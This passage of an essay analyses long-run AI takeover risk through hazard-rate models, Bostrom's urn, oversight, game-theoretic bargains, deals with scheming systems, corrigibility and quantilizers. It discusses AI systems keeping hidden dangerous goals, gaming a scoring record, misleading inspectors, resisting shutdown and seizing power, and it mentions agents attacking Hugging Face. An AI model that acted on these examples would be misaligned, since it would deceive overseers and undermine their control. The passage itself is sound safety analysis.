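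Risk could also add up faster as the number of AI systems grows. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation that any one of many actors could destroy. If the civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years with a constant number of actors, it has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years when that number grows by 1 per cent a year. AI systems could multiply much faster than that. But copies of one model would probably behave the same way, so each extra copy would add less risk than an independent actor.

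The simple formula also treats each year's risk as independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the systems have a lasting dangerous goal and, if they do, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The hazard rate in the first year is again 0.5 per cent. But the risk over a century is about 10 per cent instead of 39, because it can't exceed the 10 per cent chance that the systems have a dangerous goal.

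### An urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck. For example, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city.

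The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

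In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, the colour of a ball depends on which AI systems are running when people draw it. Machines that build houses from raw ore are a black ball in the forty-year story, though they might be a white one in a society with well-meaning AI systems. Bostrom considers much stronger surveillance as a protection against people who would misuse an invention, but it would help little in the story because the misaligned systems would probably be operating the surveillance.

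If the urn is a good analogy, the risk may depend on the number of inventions rather than the number of years. If one important invention in 2,000 is dangerous and ten appear each year, the hazard rate is about 0.5 per cent a year. If AI makes research five times as fast, people would make a century's worth of inventions in 20 years and face the same 39 per cent risk as over a century at the old pace. Slower research would not remove the danger, but it would give people more time to prepare for it.

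### A lasting danger or a passing one

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on a website for the effective altruism movement, describes a distinction that Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition and grows with time spent in it. For example, the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely they are to be hit by one. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

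That description fits an AI system that would try to take over as soon as it became superintelligent. A ticking time bomb is mainly a state risk, although each important invention adds a small step risk of its own. Society is in danger as long as misaligned systems are running and inventions that could set them off are still to come.

This state risk would become a transition risk if something reliably ended the dangerous condition. People might learn to check AI systems' goals and replace the bad ones, or they might run out of important inventions to make. A transition risk could also become a state risk. If people got through the arrival of superintelligence by restraining misaligned systems instead of correcting their goals, they would have to keep the restraints working for as long as those systems ran.

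*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar idea in its model of a *time of perils*, during which people face an extra yearly risk. The extra risk ends when the world moves out of its present state of scientific knowledge. If the hazard rate is $h$ and the dangerous condition has a constant chance $e$ of ending each year, the total risk is roughly

$$\frac{h}{h+e}.$$

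If the hazard rate $h$ is 0.5 per cent and the chance of escape $e$ is 2 per cent, the total risk is 20 per cent. If $e$ is only 0.5 per cent, the total risk is 50 per cent. Doubling $e$ reduces the total risk by as much as halving $h$.

The philosopher Toby Ord also sees the present danger as temporary. In an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, he compares it to walking along a narrow ledge with a steep drop on one side. He thinks humanity is in the most dangerous period it will ever face, because its power has grown exponentially and its wisdom has not kept up. People on a ledge can see the drop, but in a ticking-time-bomb scenario everything seems to be going well, so people may do little to end the danger.

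### Guarding AI systems for thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) consider four ways humanity might survive AI. Extremely powerful AI may be too hard to build, or people may ban it. If it does arrive, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any system that aims to. The paper calls this last possibility *oversight*. It focuses on the next few thousand years and does not count a future as survival if people live on but can no longer make meaningful choices.

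Oversight has to be extremely reliable over such a long time. At an annual hazard rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through 3,000 years is about one in three million. For a 90 per cent chance, people would need to keep the rate below about one in 28,000 a year.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that this is possible. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as the person who has to press the shutdown switch. AI could help improve safeguards, but the safeguards would sometimes fall behind new capabilities. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 per cent in most years, but rises to 5 per cent in two years of each century, when a new capability appears before anyone knows how to control it. The risk over the century is then about 11 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without those two bad years. Developers also have a reason to make a safe system more powerful, which may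 make it unsafe.

Multiplying the chances that each of the four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, gives a rough estimate of the overall danger. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that humanity is destroyed is about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the figure is 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is one in 10,000. The method shows how much people's estimates can differ but gives little help in choosing between them.

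The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh welcomes the paper's approach of assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could prevent it. Rory Svarc, of Arb Research, objects that the paper fails to show that such systems would come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress the length of time involved in their response to critics, and say that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction.

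If so, people would not be safe for thousands of years without AI either. Oversight may not have to last that long, because it only has to protect people until they can build AI systems that have no wish to take over. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year, thirty years of oversight would carry a 14 per cent risk, and at 0.1 per cent the risk would be about 3 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger against permanent oversight than against temporary oversight.

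### When a safety measure only delays failure

In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, a safety measure that keeps AI systems behaving well for longer could make the eventual failure worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent her fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so if she gets it, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

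Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will happen. The second is that people should expect a worse result the more powerful they expect AI to be when it first fails. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. The fourth is that people should not do something if they expect it to make things worse. The argument allows for uncertainty about how bad a failure would be, but it assumes that a failure is certain to happen.

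If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, failure is certain given enough time. But if the rate starts at 0.5 per cent a year and halves every 20 years, there is an 86 per cent chance that no failure ever happens. A safety measure that made the rate halve every ten years instead would cut the total risk from 14 per cent to 7, preventing some failures altogether. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can keep improving faster than the danger grows, but their reasons do not show that failure is certain.

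If the outcome is uncertain, the argument counts against some safety measures but not others. Suppose that a small failure now would do 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe later would do 100. If nobody prevents the small failure, people learn from it and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 30 per cent, so the expected harm is 31 units. A patch that prevents the small failure but leaves a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe raises the expected harm to 40 units, while a measure that corrects the systems' goals and leaves a 5 per cent chance brings it well below 31.

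The premises also concern only the first failure, which can be misleading. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it would be absurd to let the villagers die for that reason. They answer that an attack on the village might lead the town to improve its security. This is a fair point, but the case against saving the village then depends on how much the town would learn from the attack.

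Some safety measures do not help the climber get higher. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* points out that the main measure many people propose is to stop developing more powerful AI. Other measures could soften the fall. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because a falling climber could grab them. A water company that keeps its manual controls has something like these handles. If the climber is already so high that any fall would kill her, delaying the fall a little does no extra harm.

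### Would the dangerous goal last?

AI systems running in year forty would turn on people only if they had kept a dangerous goal from the start or acquired one along the way.

Computers can store a goal with very little risk of losing it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store detailed goals without loss and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. Error-correcting codes can repair damaged data, and extra copies protect against accidents. *Survival Strategies* considers a similar use of several storage devices that fail independently. If ten such devices each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, and someone replaces the broken ones every year, the chance of losing all ten in any one year is about one in ten trillion.

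But storing a goal in a file doesn't ensure that a system will keep pursuing it. A system whose goal is mixed up with everything else it has learned may end up pursuing a different goal as it learns more. An institution could guard against this by keeping an unaltered copy of the original system to check the others. In the forty-year story, people don't know about the dangerous goal, so they would have no reason to preserve it this way. A deceptive system might try to protect its goal on its own, but a system that had never thought about losing its goal probably would not.

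Retraining and replacement could therefore remove the goal by accident. If developers replace their systems every two years, and each new generation has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the goal, the goal has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting forty years. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance, the figure is 82 per cent. These calculations assume that each generation can get the goal only from the one before. But if developers keep rewarding high marks on the record, each new generation may learn to seek high marks even if it inherits nothing from the last.

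Replacing a safe system can also produce a dangerous one. Suppose each replacement has a 10 per cent chance of fixing a dangerous goal and a 1 per cent chance of introducing one where there was none. In the long run, about 9 per cent of generations will be dangerous. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous goal, the risk over a century was about 10 per cent because the systems kept the same goal. If developers replaced the systems every year, with a new 10 per cent chance each time, the risk over the century would be 39 per cent. Frequent replacement helps only if developers are getting better at producing good goals or at noticing bad ones.

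Goals might also drift during retraining, because training might not preserve any part of a goal that never affects a system's scores. Fish in dark caves can lose their sight over many generations for a similar reason: natural selection no longer preserves it. For forty years, a system that cares about people and one that wants high scores would do the same work, so concern for people could fade without anyone noticing. A dangerous goal could fade in the same way, and nobody knows which would be more common. Researchers could study this now by repeatedly retraining models on tasks where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then testing them on tasks where the goals conflict.

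## Whether law, trade and rival AI systems would keep the peace

Most people live in peace with strangers whose goals they don't share, largely because law and trade make peace more rewarding than theft. Some economists and philosophers think law and trade could also keep the peace between people and misaligned AI systems. If they are right, a system could keep a dangerous goal for forty years, gain the means to take control, and still do better by working and paying for what it wanted than by taking control.

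### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson says that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would like in the future, most wanted ones that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, and compares the choice to picking a country to move to. A sensible emigrant looks for cheap goods, demand for his skills and protection from thieves. He doesn't look for sickly neighbours he can feel superior to, or spend long studying surveys of the residents' values.

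While robots are about as capable as people, Hanson wants them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are far more capable, he compares people to pensioners living abroad, with few skills to offer but some property to live on. People will be comfortable as long as the robots respect property rights. Hanson thinks this could last a long time if the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

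One reader replied that engineers who can make robots obey the law can presumably give them other good values too. But Hanson's view doesn't require robots that are built to obey, since fear of punishment could also keep them from breaking the law. Someone would still have to enforce it, and once robots are far more capable than people, the enforcers will have to be robots.

The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, gives a reason to doubt that robots would uphold the rule of law. People value law partly because they forget things, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value it. They might still want protection from one another, but they could perhaps arrange this without extending it to people.

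### Working for a living

Matthew Barnett thinks misaligned AI systems would do well within the law. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects them to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. An AI that wanted paperclips could earn a wage and buy them, and an extremely skilled one would earn more and buy more.

A coup, by contrast, could be exposed or fail, and would destroy some of the wealth it was meant to capture. Barnett adds that AI systems become obsolete too, as newer models overtake them. A system that helped to rob people because they were obsolete would set a precedent that its successors could use against it.

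These are good reasons for a system that expects to live among equals, but weaker ones for a system that expects to win easily and has very long-term plans. If a war led to fifty years of rebuilding but gave the system control of the solar system for a million years, the delay would hardly matter to it.

Barnett once asked Carlsmith what he would call a peaceful future in which AI systems with strange goals receive equal rights and gradually and lawfully acquire most of the wealth, political power and social status. In this future, people survive and thrive, and many upload their minds to computers. Carlsmith answered that if most of the power ended up with AI systems that did not descend from human minds, he would call this a takeover, even if it happened peacefully. Whether the takeover was bad would depend partly on what the systems did with the future. If they made it nearly worthless,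 he would call them misaligned even though they had never broken a law. But he also saw a case for reserving the word "misaligned" for systems that seek power uncooperatively.

This future could arrive fairly quickly. Suppose AI systems start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while people's grows by 3 per cent. They will own half of everything after 30 years and 95 per cent after 49. They could do this without stealing anything, but people would then keep their property only because the AI systems respected the law. Hanson himself notes that natives of a democracy might worry that newcomers could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper.

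### A game between people and AI systems

The most detailed case for trade comes from a law professor, Peter Salib, and a philosopher, Simon Goldstein. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, have somewhat different goals and can plan strategically. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. The owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, since a better-aligned replacement would be more valuable, and the system will want to prevent this. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

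| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides would be better off with peace than with war. But each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

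Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be deleted would be an unreliable way to keep the peace, because the protection comes at people's expense and the AI would expect them to withdraw it. The right would also work only for some payoffs. People would have to give the AI more than the 1,000 it gets from mutual war and still keep more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. They can do this by sharing the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. If such an attack yielded only 3,999, there would not be enough to share.

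Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. A treaty not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court could hold the winner to it. But an AI could sell a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce that contract. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

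The model allows for little mistrust at first. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, trading is better than attacking only if each side thinks the other's chance of attacking is below about one in a thousand. If trade is worth 10,000, each side can tolerate a chance of up to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with contracts, if both sides are attacking, neither would gain by being the only one to stop.

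They also say that an AI that cares less about later deals would need more of them, but more deals are not always enough. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, their total value never exceeds 3,000, so an attack is always worth more. An AI that made ten deals a year would need only mild impatience to reach this rate, valuing next year's deals about 1 per cent less than this year's. If it made a thousand a year, it would have to value next year's about 63 per cent less.

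A bigger problem is that an attack always yields 5,000 in the model, even though trade makes both sides richer and so leaves more to steal. The winner of a war could also keep earning afterwards. If an AI earned 3 units a round by trading with people but could earn 4 by running their farms and power stations itself, trade would never earn it as much as war, however many rounds there were.

Salib and Goldstein cite historical and experimental evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. About twice as many studies link trade between countries to peace as find the opposite. But the people in these studies needed food, work and customers, and neither side could replace the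 other with machines.

### Hiring Betty or robbing her

An AI that was better than people at everything might still want to trade with them because of *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in legal fees she could have earned, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

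This calculation leaves out Betty's safe. If it held $5,000 and Alice could take the money without any risk, hiring Betty would still be better for Alice than doing the return herself, but robbing Betty would be better than either. Comparative advantage shows that Alice gains more from trade than from having nothing to do with Betty, but not whether she would gain even more by taking what Betty owns.

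People own many things an AI could use, such as land, factories and power stations, and they need some of them to stay alive. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers had better uses for the land that grew the horses' oats.

Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. If electricity is what limits an AI, it has a strong incentive to seize the supply and let people starve. They are more hopeful if the limit is specialised computer chips, which people don't need to live. An AI whose goal was to discover prime numbers might then pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use every chip for mathematics. This could work for a while, but over decades an AI could use electricity, land and metal to make more chips, so it would have a use for the resources people need to live.

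In the forty-year story, trade keeps the peace until the self-repairing machines end the need for human labour. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would stop working if human labour lost its value, but they think that loss may take much longer than many people expect.

### Promises that the stronger side won't keep

Even when both sides would gain from peace, they may fight because one can't trust the other to keep its promises in the future. Political scientists call this the *commitment problem*. James Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

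Suppose people and an AI side divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now would decide who gets the prize in both periods, but would destroy a tenth of it, leaving 1.8. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 1.62 to them and 0.18 to the AI side. Peace preserves the whole 2, so both sides would be better off than in a war if people got 1.7 and the AI side got 0.3.

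Now suppose everyone expects the AI side to have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the second period. Such a war would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to it, so it won't accept less than that when the time comes. Even if it gave people the whole prize in the first period, they would get at most 0.28 in the second. Its promise to take only 0.3 altogether is worthless, because nobody could hold it to that promise later. If $q$ is the AI side's chance of winning in the second period, the most that people can get from peace is

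$$1 + (1 - 0.9q).$$

| AI side's chance of winning next period | Most people can get from peace | What war now is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 42% | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.62 |

A bargain is possible only if the shift in power is small enough. A longer future makes a bargain harder to reach, because the AI side can give up only the present prize in advance. With ten periods and a single change in the AI side's strength, after the first period, people would prefer war if they expected the AI side's chance of winning to exceed about 23 per cent.

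Salib and Goldstein call this danger the Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They argue that trade avoids the trap by making both sides richer. In the example, this is true if the trade lasts. If trade with the AI side is worth an extra 0.2 to people in each period, the most they can get from peace at 80 per cent rises from 1.28 to 1.68, and they no longer prefer war. But if the invention that strengthens the AI side also ends its need for people, there is no trade in the second period. People can then get at most 1.48 from peace, so they prefer war again.

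In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, people don't expect the shift in power, so they have no reason to start a war, and peace lasts until an invention makes them the weaker side. If they did expect the shift, they might shut down systems that would never have harmed them. An AI system would also have a reason to use a brief advantage immediately if it expected to lose that advantage when people learned to detect bad goals.

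Slow progress would make war less likely, because power could shift in steps too small to be worth fighting over. But people could avoid a war and still lose control. If the AI side's chance of winning a war rose to 80 per cent through many small steps, people might never choose to fight and still end up with as little as 28 per cent of what was at stake.

*Will AI and humanity go to war* argues that people and AI systems are especially likely to face commitment problems and to misjudge who would win a war. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to understand how it works. Suppose people think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war over a single prize, and the AI side thinks its own chance is 50 per cent. People will demand at least 0.81 of the prize and the AI side at least 0.45, which adds up to more than the whole. For a similar reason, Salib and Goldstein would not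 give AI systems a general right to privacy. They would also deny AI systems the rights to copy and improve themselves, because copying or improving themselves could shift power suddenly.

### Would rival AI systems protect people?

People might be safe among much stronger AI systems if those systems restrained one another. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Those who want to break the promise have to persuade a majority to join them at the same time. They can't easily tell whom to approach, and anyone they approach may report them.

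Even a successful plot could leave its members worse off. Suppose a group of AI systems owns 90 per cent of the world's wealth and people own the rest. By robbing people and sharing the proceeds, each system would become 11 per cent richer. But the robbery would show that a majority can rob a minority and get away with it. If this raised each system's chance of later losing everything by more than 10 percentage points, the systems would do better to leave people alone, even if they didn't care about people.

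This protection is weakest when everyone can tell who would be robbed and who would be spared. If AI systems robbed only the owners of red robots, the owners of blue ones would worry about being next. The line between people and AI systems is much clearer, so an AI system could expect other AI systems to side with it and be confident that it would not be robbed next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore advises against separate laws for people and machines, and favours a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, with friendships and business ties between people and machines. But withholding rights from AI systems alone, as Salib and Goldstein recommend for safety, would make the line clearer.

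AI systems would also have a common interest in removing people's power to shut them down. Barnett accepts that shared grievances could unite them, which is one of his reasons for giving them legal rights. Apart from such grievances, he expects competing companies and different training to produce systems with different aims. He thinks any ability to combine would grow gradually, leaving people time to respond. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on this, although the agents involved were all taking the same test.

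Rivalry between AI systems also wouldn't guarantee that people keep anything. Two systems fighting over a power grid could leave a city without electricity even if neither wanted to harm it. People are safer if the rivals need human customers or workers, because each rival then loses something when another harms those people. Once the machines in the story arrive, the rivals could fight over people's property or agree to divide it.

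### Agreements with AI systems

Developers could make agreements with individual AI systems without waiting for a new legal system. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes such agreements with misaligned systems that are still too weak to take over. Such a system may expect people to replace it soon, so a modest payment could be worth more to it than a rebellion that would probably fail. Forethought's 2026 proposal to pay risk-averse systems for cooperating uses similar reasoning.

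In November 2025, Anthropic made the simpler promise of keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This may reassure a system that dislikes permanent deletion, but it offers little to one that wants to change something in the world.

An AI system has good reason to doubt larger promises. Under present law, its owner could cancel the agreement or take back the payment, and the system could not sue. It may also be unable to tell a real offer from a test. A company could reduce these doubts by keeping small promises in public and giving the money to an independent trustee. Giving the system contract and property rights would also help, provided it expected courts to keep enforcing them.

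People also need a way to check that the system has kept its side of a deal. They can test a vaccine before giving anything in return, but a promise not to seize power in twenty years is hard to check. In the two-period example, the AI side's promise about the second period was worthless because by then the AI side would be strong enough to break it. People would be much safer if they traded for something they could use at once, such as help finding dangerous goals in other systems. If that help kept the AI side's future chance of winning down to 30 per cent instead of 80, peace would again be the better choice for people.

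These agreements are most likely to work with AI systems that trust people, are easily satisfied, and could only slightly improve the chances of a later takeover. A system that could take over by itself would ask for far more. A system that has never considered a takeover might truthfully say that it has nothing to offer in exchange.

A misaligned goal can nevertheless be very easy to satisfy. The systems in the forty-year story want high marks on a record, and entering a mark takes almost no effort. People could promise the systems perfect marks for every future day they left people in control, so the systems would have much less to gain from taking over. But people would have to know what the systems wanted before the machines arrived, and for forty years people thought the systems wanted to provide good service.

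## Ways to keep AI systems safe when their options change

The developers in the forty-year story could have written rules against altering the record or locking engineers out of the grid, but nobody could have written a rule about machines that did not exist yet. To prevent this kind of disaster, a safety measure has to work for options nobody foresaw. Restrictions on what a system can do mostly guard against options people have thought of. Giving AI systems easily satisfied goals or a dislike of risk, or making agreements with them, makes a takeover less attractive to them, but these measures may not be enough once a takeover is almost sure to succeed. A more ambitious approach is to build systems that would turn down a dangerous option whenever it appeared.

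### Goals that don't have to be exactly right

Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach is close to hopeless with present methods. They think a very capable system that pursued a slightly wrong goal as hard as it could would leave almost nothing that people value. In his reply to their book, Carlsmith accepts this for systems that want to shape the long-term future, but doesn't think anyone needs to build one. Yudkowsky calls such a system a *sovereign* if people trust it to reshape the future without accepting correction. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and are *corrigible*, meaning they accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for them.

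A corrigible system would judge actions as well as results. It would obey an order to shut down, even though it could obey many more orders if it kept running. Similarly, someone who refuses to lie won't tell a lie today, even if refusing leads her to tell five next week.

Carlsmith thinks motives for turning down dangerous options can tolerate more error. An image model can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even if its concept of a cat is slightly flawed. But if it had to produce the most cat-like image possible, it would look for whatever scored highest on that concept, and any flaw could dominate the result. Turning down dangerous options is more like recognising cats. A system that cares about something close to honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", might agree with people in every case that matters.

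Whether a system agrees with its developers about a new option depends on the option. Suppose developers wanted a system never to mislead anyone, but training taught it only never to write a false sentence. The difference may seldom matter while the system can only write reports. Once it also controls the cameras that inspectors use, it can mislead them by showing only the one sound bridge in the city. A system with no reason to mislead inspectors would probably never do this, but one that wants high marks will look for ways to get them and will tend to find the gaps in its rules. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, so he wants developers to limit a system's options as well as shape its motives.

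A system must also give a rule enough weight to follow it. Many of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face knew it was wrong but took part anyway. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions would work well, and expects a system too afraid of breaking its rules to be of little use. But if a rule has only limited weight, a system can start breaking it when its options improve. The port system in the earlier example would not black out the city for control that it valued at 100. If an invention raised that value to 200 and the system expected to succeed, the same dislike of a blackout would no longer be enough to stop it.

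Carlsmith mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares show only that a system with alien motives would behave strangely in some situations. They would also need to show that it would try to seize power in the situations it actually meets. Current models often behave well in situations unlike their training, and he has seen no good argument that small errors in corrigibility are as dangerous as small errors in a long-term goal. His objection seems right against the claim that any error is fatal, but it is less reassuring about inventions, which can put a system in situations unlike any that people have observed.

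Carlsmith proposes four steps for making systems safe in such situations. Developers first train a system to follow instructions where it couldn't do great harm, then make sure it isn't faking obedience. Third, they ensure that it would still follow instructions where it could do great harm, even though they can't safely test this. Finally, they write instructions that rule out seizing power, a step he expects to be fairly easy.

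The third step matters most in a ticking-time-bomb scenario. Researchers can practise it safely by training a system in one set of harmless situations, testing it in another, and learning which changes alter its behaviour. These experiments are much faster and cheaper than those on people. Developers could also arrange for a system to become more intelligent only while it has no way to seize power, then retrain and test it at its new level.

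Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get dangerous things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. But the engineers knew a lot about the Moon beforehand, whereas nobody knows what will be invented over the next forty years. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AI systems that are smarter than people. If people have to rely on them, he wants them to move quickly to something better.

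### Extending old concepts to new cases

A rule against harming people covers an unfamiliar option only if the system can tell whether the option would harm them. Once machines can repair themselves, poisoning the human repair crews would obviously harm them, but it's less clear whether a system harms the crews by doing their work so cheaply that nobody needs them again, or by finding the exact words that persuade them to hand over the last manual controls. The people who wrote the rule may never have considered either case.

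In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that philosophers deal with problems like this when they test an idea such as knowledge or right action on unusual cases. They adjust the general principle and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. AI systems will have to extend ideas such as honesty in ways that people would endorse after careful thought. He calls this philosophy "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to do it. A superintelligent system could presumably work out how people would extend an idea, but Carlsmith worries more about whether it would be disposed to extend the idea that way itself.

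His main example is manipulation. An advanced AI might be able to predict and control people's responses much better than a parent can with a child. It could not always ask people which kinds of influence they would accept, because the case might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Their answer might also depend on how the question was worded, in which case the AI would already have to decide what counts as manipulation when it chose the wording.

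Many other cases are easier. A system needs little philosophy to recognise that killing everyone is wrong, or that it shouldn't secretly copy itself to an outside server. Mistakes about borderline cases are also often less serious. If someone values life, it may not matter much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive. Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers first build systems that avoid the obvious ways of going rogue, then use them to work on the subtler concepts. Developers may need to address manipulation sooner, though, because those first systems could already manipulate the researchers who work with them.

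Developers could begin by collecting good examples of people applying concepts to new situations, and by studying what AI systems conclude when they have time to reflect. The results will be hard to score, because no experiment can show whether an ethical judgement was right.

### What ants could ask for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks whether people could give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions even if it obeyed them. He can't give examples of the AI's options that no human could have imagined, so he writes the fictional memoirs of humans who faithfully serve ants.

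In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans do nothing, because they only carry out tasks that ants can understand. In the second, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the ants. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm.

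In later memoirs, humans take precautions. If they may only give information, they can't explain infection to an ant. If they may only take actions that ants recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

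The precautions that ants could check for themselves also rule out the antifungal, so to get it, the ants have to trust humans to judge what is good for ants. People would face a similar choice about any option they could not understand. They could forbid it and lose the benefits, or let the AI decide. Conitzer suggests that aligning superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the other problems of philosophy too. He adds that computer scientists often find good enough answers to problems that they can't solve efficiently in general.

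A ticking-time-bomb scenario doesn't require such a wide gap in understanding. In the forty-year story, people invented the machines and would have been horrified by the systems' plan if anyone had told them about it. For AI of this more modest kind, it would be very useful to require systems to explain any new kind of plan and wait for people to agree. This rule works only if the system follows it and people judge the plan well.

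People may not judge new options well. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai warns that even well-meaning AI systems could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development could not keep up. Human values, like trained models, may fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the same concern, compares a person to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and doesn't know what it ultimately wants. The page also lists drug addiction as a human form of reward hacking.

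Dai regards moral and philosophical reflection as a safety mechanism that people already have. A reader objected that reflection is the dangerous part. Someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, even though his gut feeling is that this is wrong. Reflection and gut feeling can both fail, so people have good reason to consult both and to take their time over anything they can't undo. They worked out tolerable rules for organ transplants, which no earlier society had needed, but it took them years.

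### Staying close to familiar actions

A system could avoid many of these judgements by choosing among things that people already do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a design of this kind, the *quantilizer*, by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what experienced power grid operators do in a given situation and how often they do it. The system ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of always taking the best. Within that fraction, actions the operators take more often are more likely to be picked.

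No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the operators. For any kind of harm, therefore,

$$\text{expected harm} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from the trusted distribution}.$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the system does at most ten times as much harm on average as the operators do. This is true even if all the harmful actions rank in the top tenth, so nobody has to know what is wrong with the goal.

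A smaller $q$ makes the system more useful but weakens the guarantee. Suppose that scores on the system's goal follow the standard normal distribution among the operators' actions, and that one in 100,000 of those actions causes a disaster. The last column shows what happens if that share later rises to one in 1,000:

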